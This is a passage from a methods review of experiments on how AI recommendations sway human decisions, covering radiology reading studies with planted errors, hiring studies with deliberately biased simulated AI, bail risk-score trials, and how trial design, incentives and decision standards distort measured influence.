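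With paired readings, the researchers could separate the two errors. They used the unaided readings to calculate how well the radiologist's probability and the AI's prediction together could predict the specialists' verdict, which shows how much the AI adds to what she already knows. They then tested whether her aided assessments followed this added evidence or the AI's evidence taken alone, and the AI's evidence alone fitted much better. Because a single unaided reading is noisy, they also used other radiologists' readings of the same patients.

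Underweighting alone could not explain why uncertain predictions made the radiologists worse. Someone who gives her own evidence full weight and the AI's too little moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI can't harm her decisions. Neglecting the overlap can explain the harm, which is a good reason to take this second error seriously. But this part of the analysis was not pre-registered, and it assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reports capture everything her view of the X-ray has in common with the AI's. The underweighting is more certain, because b was well below d in all three versions of the model, though it ranged from 0.25 to 0.53.

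Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors.

### When AI always comes second

Haygood and colleagues found that in 15 of the 68 experiments where memory could matter (22%), every reader saw at least one condition at the same point in the reading order.

One more recent example used mammograms of 758 women from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the work, with two readings of each examination and a discussion if either reader was suspicious. They went through all the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The original screening decisions on the same mammograms provide a further comparison:

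| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| First session, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Second session, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The researchers attribute the change between sessions to the AI. This is plausible, because the AI's threshold was meant to match the specificity of ordinary screening, so following it would lead to fewer recalls. But the radiologists' own threshold may also have changed. The researchers suggest that the radiologists recalled so many women in the study because they grew more suspicious as they noticed how many had cancer. If this suspicion faded during the six weeks, they would have recalled fewer women in the second session even without AI. That would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, which is what the study found. If their suspicion instead kept growing, the study understates the AI's effect.

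The individual changes don't establish whether the AI caused them. Between the two sets of readings, 168 results changed from suspicious to unsuspicious and only 6 changed the other way. Random inconsistency would not be so one-sided, but a general change in the threshold for suspicion could be. The average time for the two readings of an examination also fell from 21 to 13 seconds, and the speed-up that Agarwal and colleagues found suggests that practice could explain part of this reduction.

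The British mammography study with ten readers used the same reading order, and its results are similarly ambiguous. In the second round, the readers recalled fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, which could be because they followed the AI. But they also recalled fewer of the healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged, which following the AI would not explain. A general reluctance to recall women in the second round would explain both results.

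*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* also reports shorter reading times with AI. Six radiologists read every case without AI and then, two weeks later, read the same cases with it. The researchers put the cases in a new random order for the second session, which makes it harder to remember a case from its place in the list. This doesn't remove the effect of practice, because every radiologist still read with AI second.

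In the Karolinska study, the researchers could have used AI for half the mammograms in the first session and for the other half in the second. Any general change in the readers' threshold or speed would then have affected both conditions equally. If AI has to come second, researchers need a comparison group that reads the cases twice without it, like the second-look control in a sequential workflow.

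## Randomizing what the recommendation says

Studies that compare decisions with and without AI measure the effect of whatever mix of good and bad advice the AI gave. They don't show how people would have responded if the advice on a case had been different. To find out, researchers show everyone a recommendation and vary what it says, so that the same case comes with a "yes" for some people and a "no" for others.

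### The effect of display and the effect of content

Suppose managers would invite 50% of a set of job applicants to interview without AI. If every application comes with the advice "invite", they invite 70%. If the same applications come with "reject", they invite 30%. The effect of the content is the difference between the last two figures:

effect of content = 70% − 30% = 40 points

The effect of showing the advice depends on how often the AI recommends each option. If it recommends inviting half of these applicants, the invitations gained and lost cancel out, and managers still invite 50%. If it recommends inviting 80% of them, the invitation rate rises by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. An employer who randomly hid the advice of the AI that recommends inviting half, and looked only at the invitation rate, could conclude that managers ignored it, even though they are 40 points more likely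 to invite an applicant when it recommends inviting them than when it recommends against it.

The effect of content therefore shows how much harm a wrong or biased recommendation could do, even when the effect of display is zero.

Randomizing the content also removes the main difficulty with agreement rates. If a coin toss decides whether each case carries a "yes" or a "no", people's own decisions would match the advice half the time, whatever those decisions are. The unaided agreement rate, q, is then 0.5 by design. With s again as the switch rate, and t as the rate at which people abandon an answer that matched the advice:

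1. observed agreement = 0.5(1 − t) + 0.5s
2. s − t = 2 × observed agreement − 1

The managers in the example follow the advice 70% of the time, so s − t = 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which is again the effect of content.

Advice chosen by coin toss is useless, though, and people may soon notice. Most experimenters therefore give correct advice on most cases and plant errors in the rest. They can match cases on difficulty and randomly choose which ones get wrong advice. It is safer to give correct advice on each case to some participants and wrong advice to others, so that a hard case can't distort the comparison. Planting errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, so these studies use stored or invented cases.

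### Hiring advice that favours one group

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants to choose three of five candidates to interview for a job. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth had a résumé for a different job. Candidates' names and their memberships in student and heritage groups signalled race. To make the first four candidates equally good, the researchers had 40 other people rate work histories written by ChatGPT. For each job, they used the four histories with the most similar ratings.

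Each participant made one shortlist without AI and then three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Each shortlist had three candidates, so every shortlist without the unqualified candidate had either a White or a non-White majority. The table gives the estimated share with a White majority.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
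|---|---|---|
| Always favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

For high-status jobs, reversing the severe bias changed the share by 81 percentage points, but the average of the two severe conditions was 50%, almost the same as without AI. If half of employers had one of these tools and half had the other, an experiment that only switched the tools on and off would show almost no effect on the overall share. For low-status jobs, reversing the bias changed the share by 71 points, and the average was 8 points above the share without AI.

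The neutral condition is a less useful guide to the effect of showing recommendations. The neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate, so someone who copied both would still choose the third candidate on their own, and that choice would determine whether most of their picks were White. The recommendations could therefore determine two of the three picks without changing the measured result.

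If nobody moved away from the advice, the switch rate for high-status jobs is (90.4 − 49.3) / (100 − 49.3) = 81% when the AI always favoured White candidates, and also 81% when the AI's preference was reversed. On this assumption, participants who would otherwise have chosen mostly candidates from the other group followed the AI about four times out of five.

This rate is very high partly because the candidates were equally good. A participant with no strong preference loses nothing by taking the AI's suggestion, but a manager who can see that one applicant is better has a reason to reject a recommendation for another. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would follow plainly bad advice.

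The researchers' attention check may also have raised the rate a little. It discarded 345 of 2,300 shortlists for including the unqualified candidate. A careless participant who picked three of the five candidates at random would fail this check 60% of the time. One who copied the severely biased AI's two recommendations and picked the third candidate at random would fail about 33% of the time. The check therefore removed a smaller share of the careless people who followed the AI than of those who ignored it.

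Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severely biased recommendations changed choices by an average of 4 points when the bias matched racial stereotypes and 49 points when it went against them.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures unconscious associations between race and status. These participants made less stereotyped choices, and the researchers suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI. The evidence for this is thin, because greater resilience would mean a smaller gap between the top and bottom rows of the table, and the researchers report no significant effect of that kind.

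Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, used a milder form of bias and a longer series of decisions. Each of the 294 people in their analysis chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times without AI, then 20 times with it, then 20 times without it again. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. In each phase, 14 of the 20 pairs matched a man with a woman. For those pairs, the AI always recommended the man to some groups of participants and always recommended the woman to others. For the remaining pairs, it recommended the candidate with the higher total score.

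When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the AI 70% of the time. About half of them had an AI that favoured men, and half had one that favoured women. Participants who already preferred men would agree with the first AI more often and the second less often, so without AI advice, participants' choices should have matched the recommendations about 50% of the time on average. On that assumption, the effect of the recommendation's content was 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 40 points. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the researchers chose pairs in which the recommended candidate was better on at least one score.

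Only 8 of the 294 participants reported noticing any systematic bias. The question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed anything about the AI, so others may have noticed the bias without saying so. Still, the low number makes sense, because each recommendation was defensible on its own and the bias was visible only across many pairs. A manager who reviews one recommendation at a time has little chance of catching this kind of fault.

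### After the AI is removed

The first 20 choices in Kuhl and Bush's experiment measure how much each person favours men or women before the AI is introduced. The last 20 test whether any influence lasts after the AI is removed. If someone picks the man in 50% of evenly matched pairs at the start and 60% at the end, their preference has shifted by 10 percentage points from their own starting point. A lasting shift would be carry-over, which can distort crossover studies.

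Participants who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the AI's bias. Those who had also seen explanations, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B", shifted in the opposite direction. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

This is weaker evidence than the 70% figure. To keep qualifications out of the comparison, Kuhl and Bush used only pairs with equal total scores, which left 130 people in four groups of 31 to 37. They describe the experiment as randomized, but they recruited the groups in successive runs, so different kinds of people may have signed up for each.

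Because no group worked without AI throughout, boredom or practice could explain a shift in any one group. But either should affect the groups with opposite biases alike, so neither can easily explain why those groups diverged.

Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people react against the AI's preferences, perhaps without realizing it. That is speculative, since hardly anyone noticed the bias. They had predicted the opposite, a shift towards the AI's bias, so the result needs replication before anyone redesigns explanations because of it. The test also came straight after the AI phase, in a session that averaged 28 minutes, so it doesn't show whether either shift would last until the next day.

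### Errors that people would have made anyway

The candidates in the hiring experiments were equally good by design, so there was no correct answer. Medical decisions usually have a correct answer, and researchers want to know how many errors wrong advice causes.

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues can't settle this, because it had no readings without AI. The supposed AI suggested the correct grade for the first ten mammograms, which gave it credibility, as *Augmentation or erosion?* explains. It then suggested a wrong grade for 12 of the next 40. The gap in radiologists' accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions is the effect of the suggestions' content, provided that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. For inexperienced radiologists, the gap was 60 percentage points.

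Inexperienced readers made errors on about 80% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The number that the AI caused depends on how they would have done alone:

| Accuracy without AI (assumed) | Gain from correct advice | Loss from wrong advice | Errors caused, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 points | 45 points | 45 |
| 35% | 45 points | 15 points | 15 |

Both rows fit the published results. In the first row, the tool mainly makes good judgments worse when it is wrong, while in the second it mainly improves poor judgments when it is right.

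*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing baseline, because its nine readers also rated the scans without AI. Where the AI had flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers gave 23 suspicious ratings out of 30 with AI and 11 out of 30 without it, so the AI could have caused a net 12 of the 23. Very experienced readers gave 11 suspicious ratings out of 30 both with and without AI, so on balance the false flags had no effect on them.

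Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, combined planted errors with a baseline. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then three times with a sham AI that was wrong on 12 of them. The researchers can therefore subtract the mistakes that each radiologist made on those 12 X-rays without AI. They also varied the instructions in the later sessions, for example by telling the radiologists in one condition that the AI's results would not be saved.

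A baseline is useful only if researchers subtract it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps of the areas it had relied on. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's grades up or down by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade first, they followed the altered grades in 65 of 180 readings (36%), which the study counts as automation bias.

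Some of those 65 were probably the radiologists' own mistakes, because a radiologist can easily be one category off without AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) similarly counts any radiology resident's answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias.

In the same study, radiologists also graded some cases before seeing the AI's grade. They then gave up a correct grade for the altered one in 61 of 180 readings (34%). This is better evidence of influence, because their own first answers were correct.

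With heat maps, both rates fell by about half, to 18% and 17%. The heat maps may well have helped, but radiologists saw them in the third session, when they were viewing the mammograms again after a session of advice with frequent errors. A group that saw heat maps in the second session would show how much of the improvement came from that experience.

Comparison with decisions made without AI can also reveal a change in the kind of errors people make, even when the number of errors stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had recommendations from GPT-4 that were fixed at 70% accuracy. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those with recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present.

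Benk and Miller measured this threshold with signal detection theory:

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes that she accepts, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower c means that she accepts themes on weaker evidence. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a c of 0.64. If she instead accepts 60% and 20%, her c falls to 0.29. With equal numbers of real and false themes, she is right 70% of the time in both cases, but in the second she misses fewer real themes and accepts more false ones. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with them.

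Benk and Miller attribute the change to how the software presents its help, but it could also have come from the content of the recommendations. People working alone were cautious about accepting themes, so an AI that recommended "present" more often than they chose it would lower their threshold simply because they followed it. Randomizing the recommendations could separate these explanations. If people accept more themes even when the AI recommends "absent", then receiving a recommendation affects them, whatever its content.

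### Planted errors and real ones

Results from planted errors may not carry over to practice, partly because experimenters plant far more errors than a usable product would make, so that they have enough to study. Participants who keep seeing errors may grow wary, and each error then influences them less than it would in a clinic. The total harm will still look too large, because it also depends on the number of errors.

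Planted errors can also differ in kind from real ones. A flag placed at random on a clear image contradicts what the radiologist sees, so she may reject it more readily than a real error. The one-category changes in Pesapane's study may have been harder to reject, because the researchers chose them to be plausible. Real errors also tend to fall on cases that people find hard. In the British study by Taib and colleagues, readers working alone correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, so those false alarms could turn fewer correct decisions into wrong ones than false alarms planted on easy images could.

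Researchers have answered these objections in several ways, one of which is to use realistic error rates. For their moderate conditions, Wilson and colleagues had three existing language models rank résumés and measured how often each model favored White candidates. They then gave the simulated AI about the same degree of bias, in either the same direction or the opposite one. The gap between the two directions was still 50 points for high-status jobs. However, only the rates came from real models, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no access to the proprietary systems employers use.

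Researchers can also collect errors from a real system, as Taib and colleagues did with a commercial product from Lunit. On their 60 mammograms, the AI correctly classified 26 cancers and 6 healthy women, missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. Radiologists could meet these errors at work, but not at this rate of 28 in 60 cases (47%).

When a study uses an AI's real errors, the researchers don't control what the AI recommends. The cancers the AI missed were not chosen at random, so comparing them with the cancers it found would mix the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the films. The study instead relies on earlier readings of the same films without AI. Researchers could combine real errors with random assignment by taking films that a real AI got wrong and showing its actual output to a random half of the readers and a corrected version to the other half.

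Studies of real and planted errors have also led to different advice for developers. According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false alarms. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study did not dismiss them, and Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Experience may explain the difference, since the British readers had a median of 14 years' experience and false alarms made no overall difference to the very experienced aneurysm readers. A vendor whose customers include trainees should therefore be careful about accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

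Researchers can also reweight their results to match the mix of cases in practice. In the British test set, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%), and the readers' sensitivity on those cancers was 32 percentage points lower with AI. This implies a loss of about 0.35 × 32 = 11 points across all cancers, before counting any gain on the cancers that the AI marked correctly. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers in ordinary screening, the same calculation would give a loss of about 3 points.

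This calculation makes the doubtful assumption that readers respond to an error the same way whether errors are common or rare. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change after a software update. An error that comes after months of good advice could therefore lead to a loss of more than 32 points.

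Reweighting also can't correct for the way people behave in a test with unusually many cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) recalculates its results for a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer. When a radiologist read first, the second reader's decisions caught 90.7% of cancers and recalled 16.4% of healthy women. The estimated recall rate is therefore 0.006 × 90.7% + 0.994 × 16.4% = 16.8%. When the AI read first, the estimate is 20.8%. Radiologists in the German screening study recalled only about 4% of women. Reweighting corrects the proportion of cancers, but it still uses rates from radiologists who recalled far more healthy women than they would in ordinary screening. In the Karolinska study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists likewise recalled a third of healthy women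 when half of the mammograms showed cancer.

Ordinary screening has the opposite problem, because people overlook more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that software that marks suspicious areas reduces this tendency when it is accurate, but leads people to miss more cancers when it is wrong. The benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice may therefore both be different in ordinary screening than in an enriched test. Researchers could check by adding a few stored cases with known AI errors to long sessions in which cancer is rare, though they would need many more readings to collect the same number of errors.

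Participants in the hiring studies seem to have been less suspicious of the experiment itself. Wilson and colleagues told participants that the research was about efficiency and whether AI recommendations resembled human ones, and they made the unqualified candidate someone of a third race to obscure the comparison. Only five of Kuhl and Bush's participants worked out that the experiment was about AI's influence on gender bias.

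## How an experiment can change the influence it measures

Suppose a court wants to know what would happen if its judge saw a risk score in every case, and runs a trial that shows her the score in a random half of them. She may not treat the score as she would if she always saw it. She may give it little weight, because she wants to treat similar defendants alike and can't use the score for all of them. She may also learn how the tool rates defendants and start rating them the same way in cases where she doesn't see the score. Either habit would make her decisions differ less between the two halves of the trial than they would between always seeing the score and never seeing it.

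Interference occurs when showing or hiding the recommendation on one case changes the decision on another. A case then no longer has a single unaided decision. The judge may decide it one way if she has never seen the tool, and another way if she uses the tool every day but the printout is missing for this case.

### Three reasons why responsiveness might change

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how this could distort a trial. Each judge in their model has a default decision for every case, which she makes if she sees no recommendation. If she sees one that differs from her default, the probability that she follows it is the switch rate, which they call her responsiveness. In their model, this rate depends on the judge and also on how often she sees the tool, how many alerts it raises and how many errors she notices.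 Earlier work mostly treated it as a fixed trait of the judge.

In the exposure model, a judge becomes more responsive as she sees recommendations in a larger share of her cases. Suppose her responsiveness is 0.3 plus 0.4 times that share, and that following the tool in every case would raise her detention rate by 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The effect of the tool on her detention rate is then:

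- 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.10 in a trial that shows it in half of her cases;
- 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.14 if she sees it in all of them.

The trial underestimates the effect of full use by 4 points, and adding more cases would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Alerts cause an error in the opposite direction. A judge or doctor can act on only so many warnings, so in this model she becomes less responsive as the share of her cases with a visible "high risk" alert rises. Suppose her responsiveness is 0.5 minus 0.4 times that share, and the tool rates half of all cases as high risk. She sees alerts in 25% of her cases during the trial and in 50% under full use. The model for errors uses the same formula, but replaces the share of cases with an alert with the share in which she notices a wrong recommendation. The table assumes that the tool is wrong in a quarter of cases.

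| What changes responsiveness | Responsiveness, half of cases shown | Effect in the trial | Responsiveness, all cases shown | Effect of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Alerts | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Noticed errors | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The result for errors is the least convincing. It holds only if the user learns that the tool was wrong before she decides the next case, which may happen in a hospital but rarely happens at a bail hearing, as Raji and Liu acknowledge. It also depends on counting errors as a share of all cases, including those where she didn't see the recommendation. If she judged the tool only by the recommendations she saw, she would find the same 25% error rate in the trial and under full use, and the bias would disappear. Counting all cases makes more sense for alerts, because each one takes up time or a hospital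 bed.

Several of these mechanisms may operate at once and partly cancel out, so an analyst can't tell in advance whether a trial's estimate is too high or too low. Even the direction of the alert effect is uncertain, since Raji and Liu cite research in which overloaded people relied more on recommendations because thinking for themselves took too long. Responsiveness can also change after a trial ends. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on algorithms in college advising, warns that if a tool starts to raise more false alarms, staff may rely on it differently than they did in the experiment.

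### Simulations and evidence from the bail trial

Raji and Liu ran simulations that combined real cases and recommendations from the Dane County bail trial with invented judges who followed the three models. In the exposure simulations, the estimated effect on decisions was largest when one judge saw the recommendation in all of her cases and another saw it in none. Dividing the cases among judges in different ways changed the estimate by a factor of up to ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Only 154 of the 1,891 defendants were non-white women, so any estimate for them is unstable.

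For the simulation of alerts, the main text reports that a tool with more alerts had a smaller measured effect, as the model implies. The appendix reports the opposite, so this simulation adds little evidence. In the simulations of noticed errors, a more accurate tool had a larger effect.

These simulations can't show whether real judges behave this way, because Raji and Liu programmed the behaviour in. They also had to use the real judge's recorded decisions as the defaults, although he had seen the printout before deciding half the cases. They present the exercise as an illustration of their model and draw no statistical conclusions from it.

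Raji and Liu looked for an exposure effect in the real judge's behaviour. On some of the 274 hearing days he happened to see more printouts than on others. On those days he tended to agree with the tool more often in cases with a printout (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in cases without one (−0.18). Raji and Liu call this far from conclusive, and it could be an artefact of how agreement was counted. Recording zero agreement in printout cases on days when he saw no printouts would produce a correlation like the first. Recording zero agreement in cases without a printout on days when every case had one would produce a correlation like the second. These errors would also lower the daily averages, which are suspiciously low. His average daily agreement was 70.1% with a printout, compared with 75.5% across all such cases, and 65.9% without one, compared with 69.9%.

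### Why a test for interference can miss it

Imai and colleagues had already tested the Dane County data for interference by checking whether the judge's decisions depended on how many people had a printout on the previous hearing date. They found no significant evidence of this, but they warn that the test could reliably detect only a large effect. They calculated that it had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the odds of a harsher decision were 2.7 times as high when everyone on the previous date had a printout as when no one did. An effect of that size would raise a cash bail rate of 25% to about 48%.

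A more sensitive version of the test might still find nothing. Such tests reshuffle which cases had a printout and check whether the real order fits the decisions better than the shuffled ones do. Reshuffling keeps the overall share of cases with a printout at about one half. Raji and Liu point out that if responsiveness depends on this share, it soon settles at a constant level. After 200 cases, the share that a judge has seen with a printout will typically be within 3.5 percentage points of 50%, whatever the order, so with the slope of 0.4 from the example, her responsiveness varies by only about 0.014. She may be much less responsive than she would be under full use, but this is equally true of every case, so comparing different orders would not detect it.

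The trial's main results can't settle the question either, because the judge had only one level of exposure. If he never moved away from the tool's advice, his switch rate was about 19%. If that rate is fixed, showing him every printout would raise agreement by the same 5.6 points that the trial found. If it is proportional to exposure, showing him every printout would double it to about 38% and raise agreement by about 11 points.

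### Randomizing people instead of cases

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some decision-makers to always see the recommendation and others to never see it. They can also randomly assign people to see it in none, half or all of their cases. In the exposure example, people who saw half of the recommendations would have a responsiveness of 0.5 and people who saw all of them 0.7, so researchers could estimate how steeply responsiveness rises with exposure. Raji and Liu borrow this idea from economics, where researchers studying help for job seekers have varied the share who receive it across local labour markets.

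The cost is a much larger sample, because people differ from each other even without AI. Suppose 20 judges decide 200 cases each. They require bail in 25% of cases on average, but their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Randomizing the 4,000 cases gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the effect on the bail rate. Randomizing the judges gives:

√[4 × (0.10² + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) / 20] = 0.047, or 4.7 points

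To get back to 1.4 points, the researchers would need about 230 judges. Giving each of the 20 judges more cases would barely help, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between judges.

An easier remedy is to record each judge's decisions before the trial and compare how much the judges' bail rates change. With 200 earlier decisions per judge, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points. This assumes that a judge's bail rate would otherwise stay the same, apart from chance variation.

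*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, of which 69% randomized decision-makers and 19% randomized individual decisions. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use. In the median trial, each participant made 28 decisions, which leaves little time to develop habits, even if AI assists with every one.

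Wang and Baiocchi propose a design to measure these changes. Some people always have the AI, some never have it, some start using it at randomly chosen times, and some lose it at randomly chosen times. Suppose the researchers look at agreement with the AI's recommendations in the sixth month:

| Group | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% |
| Got the AI this month | 76% |
| Have had the AI from the start | 84% |
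| Had the AI until this month | 73% |

The effect of full use is 84 − 70 = 14 points. Of these, 6 come from simply having the AI (76 − 70) and 8 from having grown used to it (84 − 76). People who have just lost the AI still agree with it 3 points more often than people who never had it, so some of its influence persists in their unaided decisions. Wang and Baiocchi define these effects in terms of outcomes, such as whether a patient gets the right diagnosis. If people who had just lost the AI did worse on that measure than people who never had it, that would suggest that using it had eroded their skills.

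With 12 monthly steps, the design has 24 groups, so it needs at least 24 people and in practice many more. It also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout, which rules out chatbots that adapt to their users.

When a trial has few decision-makers, randomizing cases may still give the better estimate despite its bias. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who gradually come to follow an AI more. When regular use raised their chance of agreeing with the AI by 20 percentage points, the new design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the effect of full use more accurately than randomizing cases did. When regular use raised it by 5 points, the design needed about 3,700. Few hospitals or courts could recruit that many, so a trial with a dozen specialists may do better to randomize cases and acknowledge the likely bias.

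Hiding the recommendation in only a few cases also reduces the bias. In the exposure example, a judge who sees it in 95% of her cases has a responsiveness of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68. The measured effect is then 0.136, close to the 0.14 under full use. This uneven split needs about five times as many cases as an even one for the same precision. The cases without a recommendation would also show only how a regular user decides when the tool is missing. Because of carry-over, she may decide differently than if she had never had it.

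Randomizing people doesn't help if they influence each other. Doctors talk to colleagues about whether a tool is any good, and a patient sent to intensive care because of an alert may take the last bed from another doctor's patient. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites in such cases, but there are fewer sites than doctors, so the estimates become less precise again.

### Being observed

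People may also behave differently because they know researchers are studying them. A doctor might read more carefully than usual, or follow the AI because she thinks the researchers hope she will. The Dane County judge knew about the trial and knew which group each case was in.

If observation makes people more careful both with and without AI, subtracting one condition from the other doesn't cancel out the effect of the extra care, because careful people leave the AI fewer mistakes to correct. Consider only the films that the AI gets right, and suppose people adopt its answer in half of the cases where they would otherwise be wrong. If they would normally get 70% of these films right alone, the advice adds 0.5 × 30 = 15 percentage points to their accuracy on these films. If observation makes them careful enough to get 80% right alone, the advice adds only 10 points.

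Researchers can check whether a trial has shifted the baseline by comparing its unaided decisions with decisions the same people made on similar cases before the trial. A difference would suggest that observation, interference or some other part of the trial caused the shift, unless something else changed at the same time.

### Pay and motivation

Online participants lack the strong reasons that judges and radiologists have to get a decision right. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of the 88 studies that described how they paid participants, 41 mentioned only a base payment, with no bonus for good decisions. Kaur and colleagues warn that money can replace the stakes of the decision as participants' main motive.

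A participant on flat pay earns the most per hour by finishing quickly. Weak incentives will therefore tend to exaggerate the AI's influence in a concurrent workflow, where the quickest option is often to copy the AI, and understate it in a sequential workflow, where the quickest option is to keep the first answer. When participants are poorly motivated, a comparison of the two workflows may partly measure which response takes the least effort in each.

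Bonuses help only if they are large enough for participants to notice. In one study that Kaur and colleagues quote, participants received $1 for taking part and could earn up to another $1 for accurate forecasts. Spread over 50 forecasts, that bonus would be worth at most two cents per forecast. Crowd workers would still differ from judges if they were paid more, but researchers can vary the bonus at random and see whether the AI's influence changes. If the influence falls sharply as the bonus rises, they should be wary of applying the results to professionals.

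### Lay participants in place of experts

In Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance, 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices. Crowd workers are cheaper than specialists and available in large numbers.

Novices are likely to be more open to influence because they have less knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's. Experience made a large difference even among the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues studied, so the gap between crowd workers and specialists is probably larger.

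Experts may also respond to advice in ways that novices can't. A radiologist can check a flagged region against an older scan, or recognize a kind of shadow that often causes software errors. Lay participants are a reasonable choice for studying advice to the general public, such as an app that suggests whether a mole needs a doctor's attention. They are also useful for comparing versions of an interface before an expensive trial, as long as the researchers then test the best versions on the people who will use them.

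### When an experiment can call a decision flawed

Many studies go beyond measuring influence and conclude that people relied on an AI too much or too little. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that this conclusion requires a standard for the best decision, and that participants must have had enough information to work it out. They set four minimum requirements, which they illustrate with an imaginary study of people booking flights with AI advice:

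- a state, meaning an uncertain fact with a true answer, such as whether the flight will be delayed;
- information about the state, including enough background to interpret it, such as how often flights are late and how reliable the AI is;
- a set of actions, here to book or not to book;
- a scoring rule that gives the value of each action in each state.

In their example, the scores are:

| | No delay | Delay |
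|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | +0.8 |

Suppose the AI predicts no delay with 60% confidence, and its confidence is accurate. Booking is worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.10 on average, and not booking is worth −0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = +0.02. The best decision is not to book, even though the flight will probably be on time. A researcher who checks only whether people's choices match what happened would mark this decision as wrong 60% of the time, and might conclude that people distrust AI. Participants who never saw the scores would have to guess how bad a delay is, and their guesses would differ.

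Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which set tasks that could meet these requirements. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants in at least one condition enough information to identify the best decision, while 25 did not and four reported too little detail to tell. Only seven consistently judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay.

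Another common fault was to tell participants how accurate the AI had been on test data and then show them cases on which its accuracy was different. Experiments with planted errors can easily do this. If researchers tell a participant that an AI is right 90% of the time but make it wrong in 30% of cases, following it may be sensible given what she knows.

Leaving the goal of an experiment open doesn't necessarily make it more realistic, even though real bail judges don't get a table of scores either. Jessica Hullman argues this in a blog post on an earlier version of the paper. People bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to their work, so the mixture of guesses that a vague task produces need not resemble the mixture in a real court. She calls the resulting variation "heterogeneity by design", and researchers can't separate it from real differences in how well people decide.

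This reply is strong when a study claims to have found bias or overreliance, but a study that measures only influence doesn't need a best answer. The hiring experiments, for example, could show that recommendations changed people's choices between equally good candidates. Even so, participants who don't know what counts as a good answer may take the AI's recommendation as a hint about what the researchers want, which would make its influence seem larger than it would be at work.

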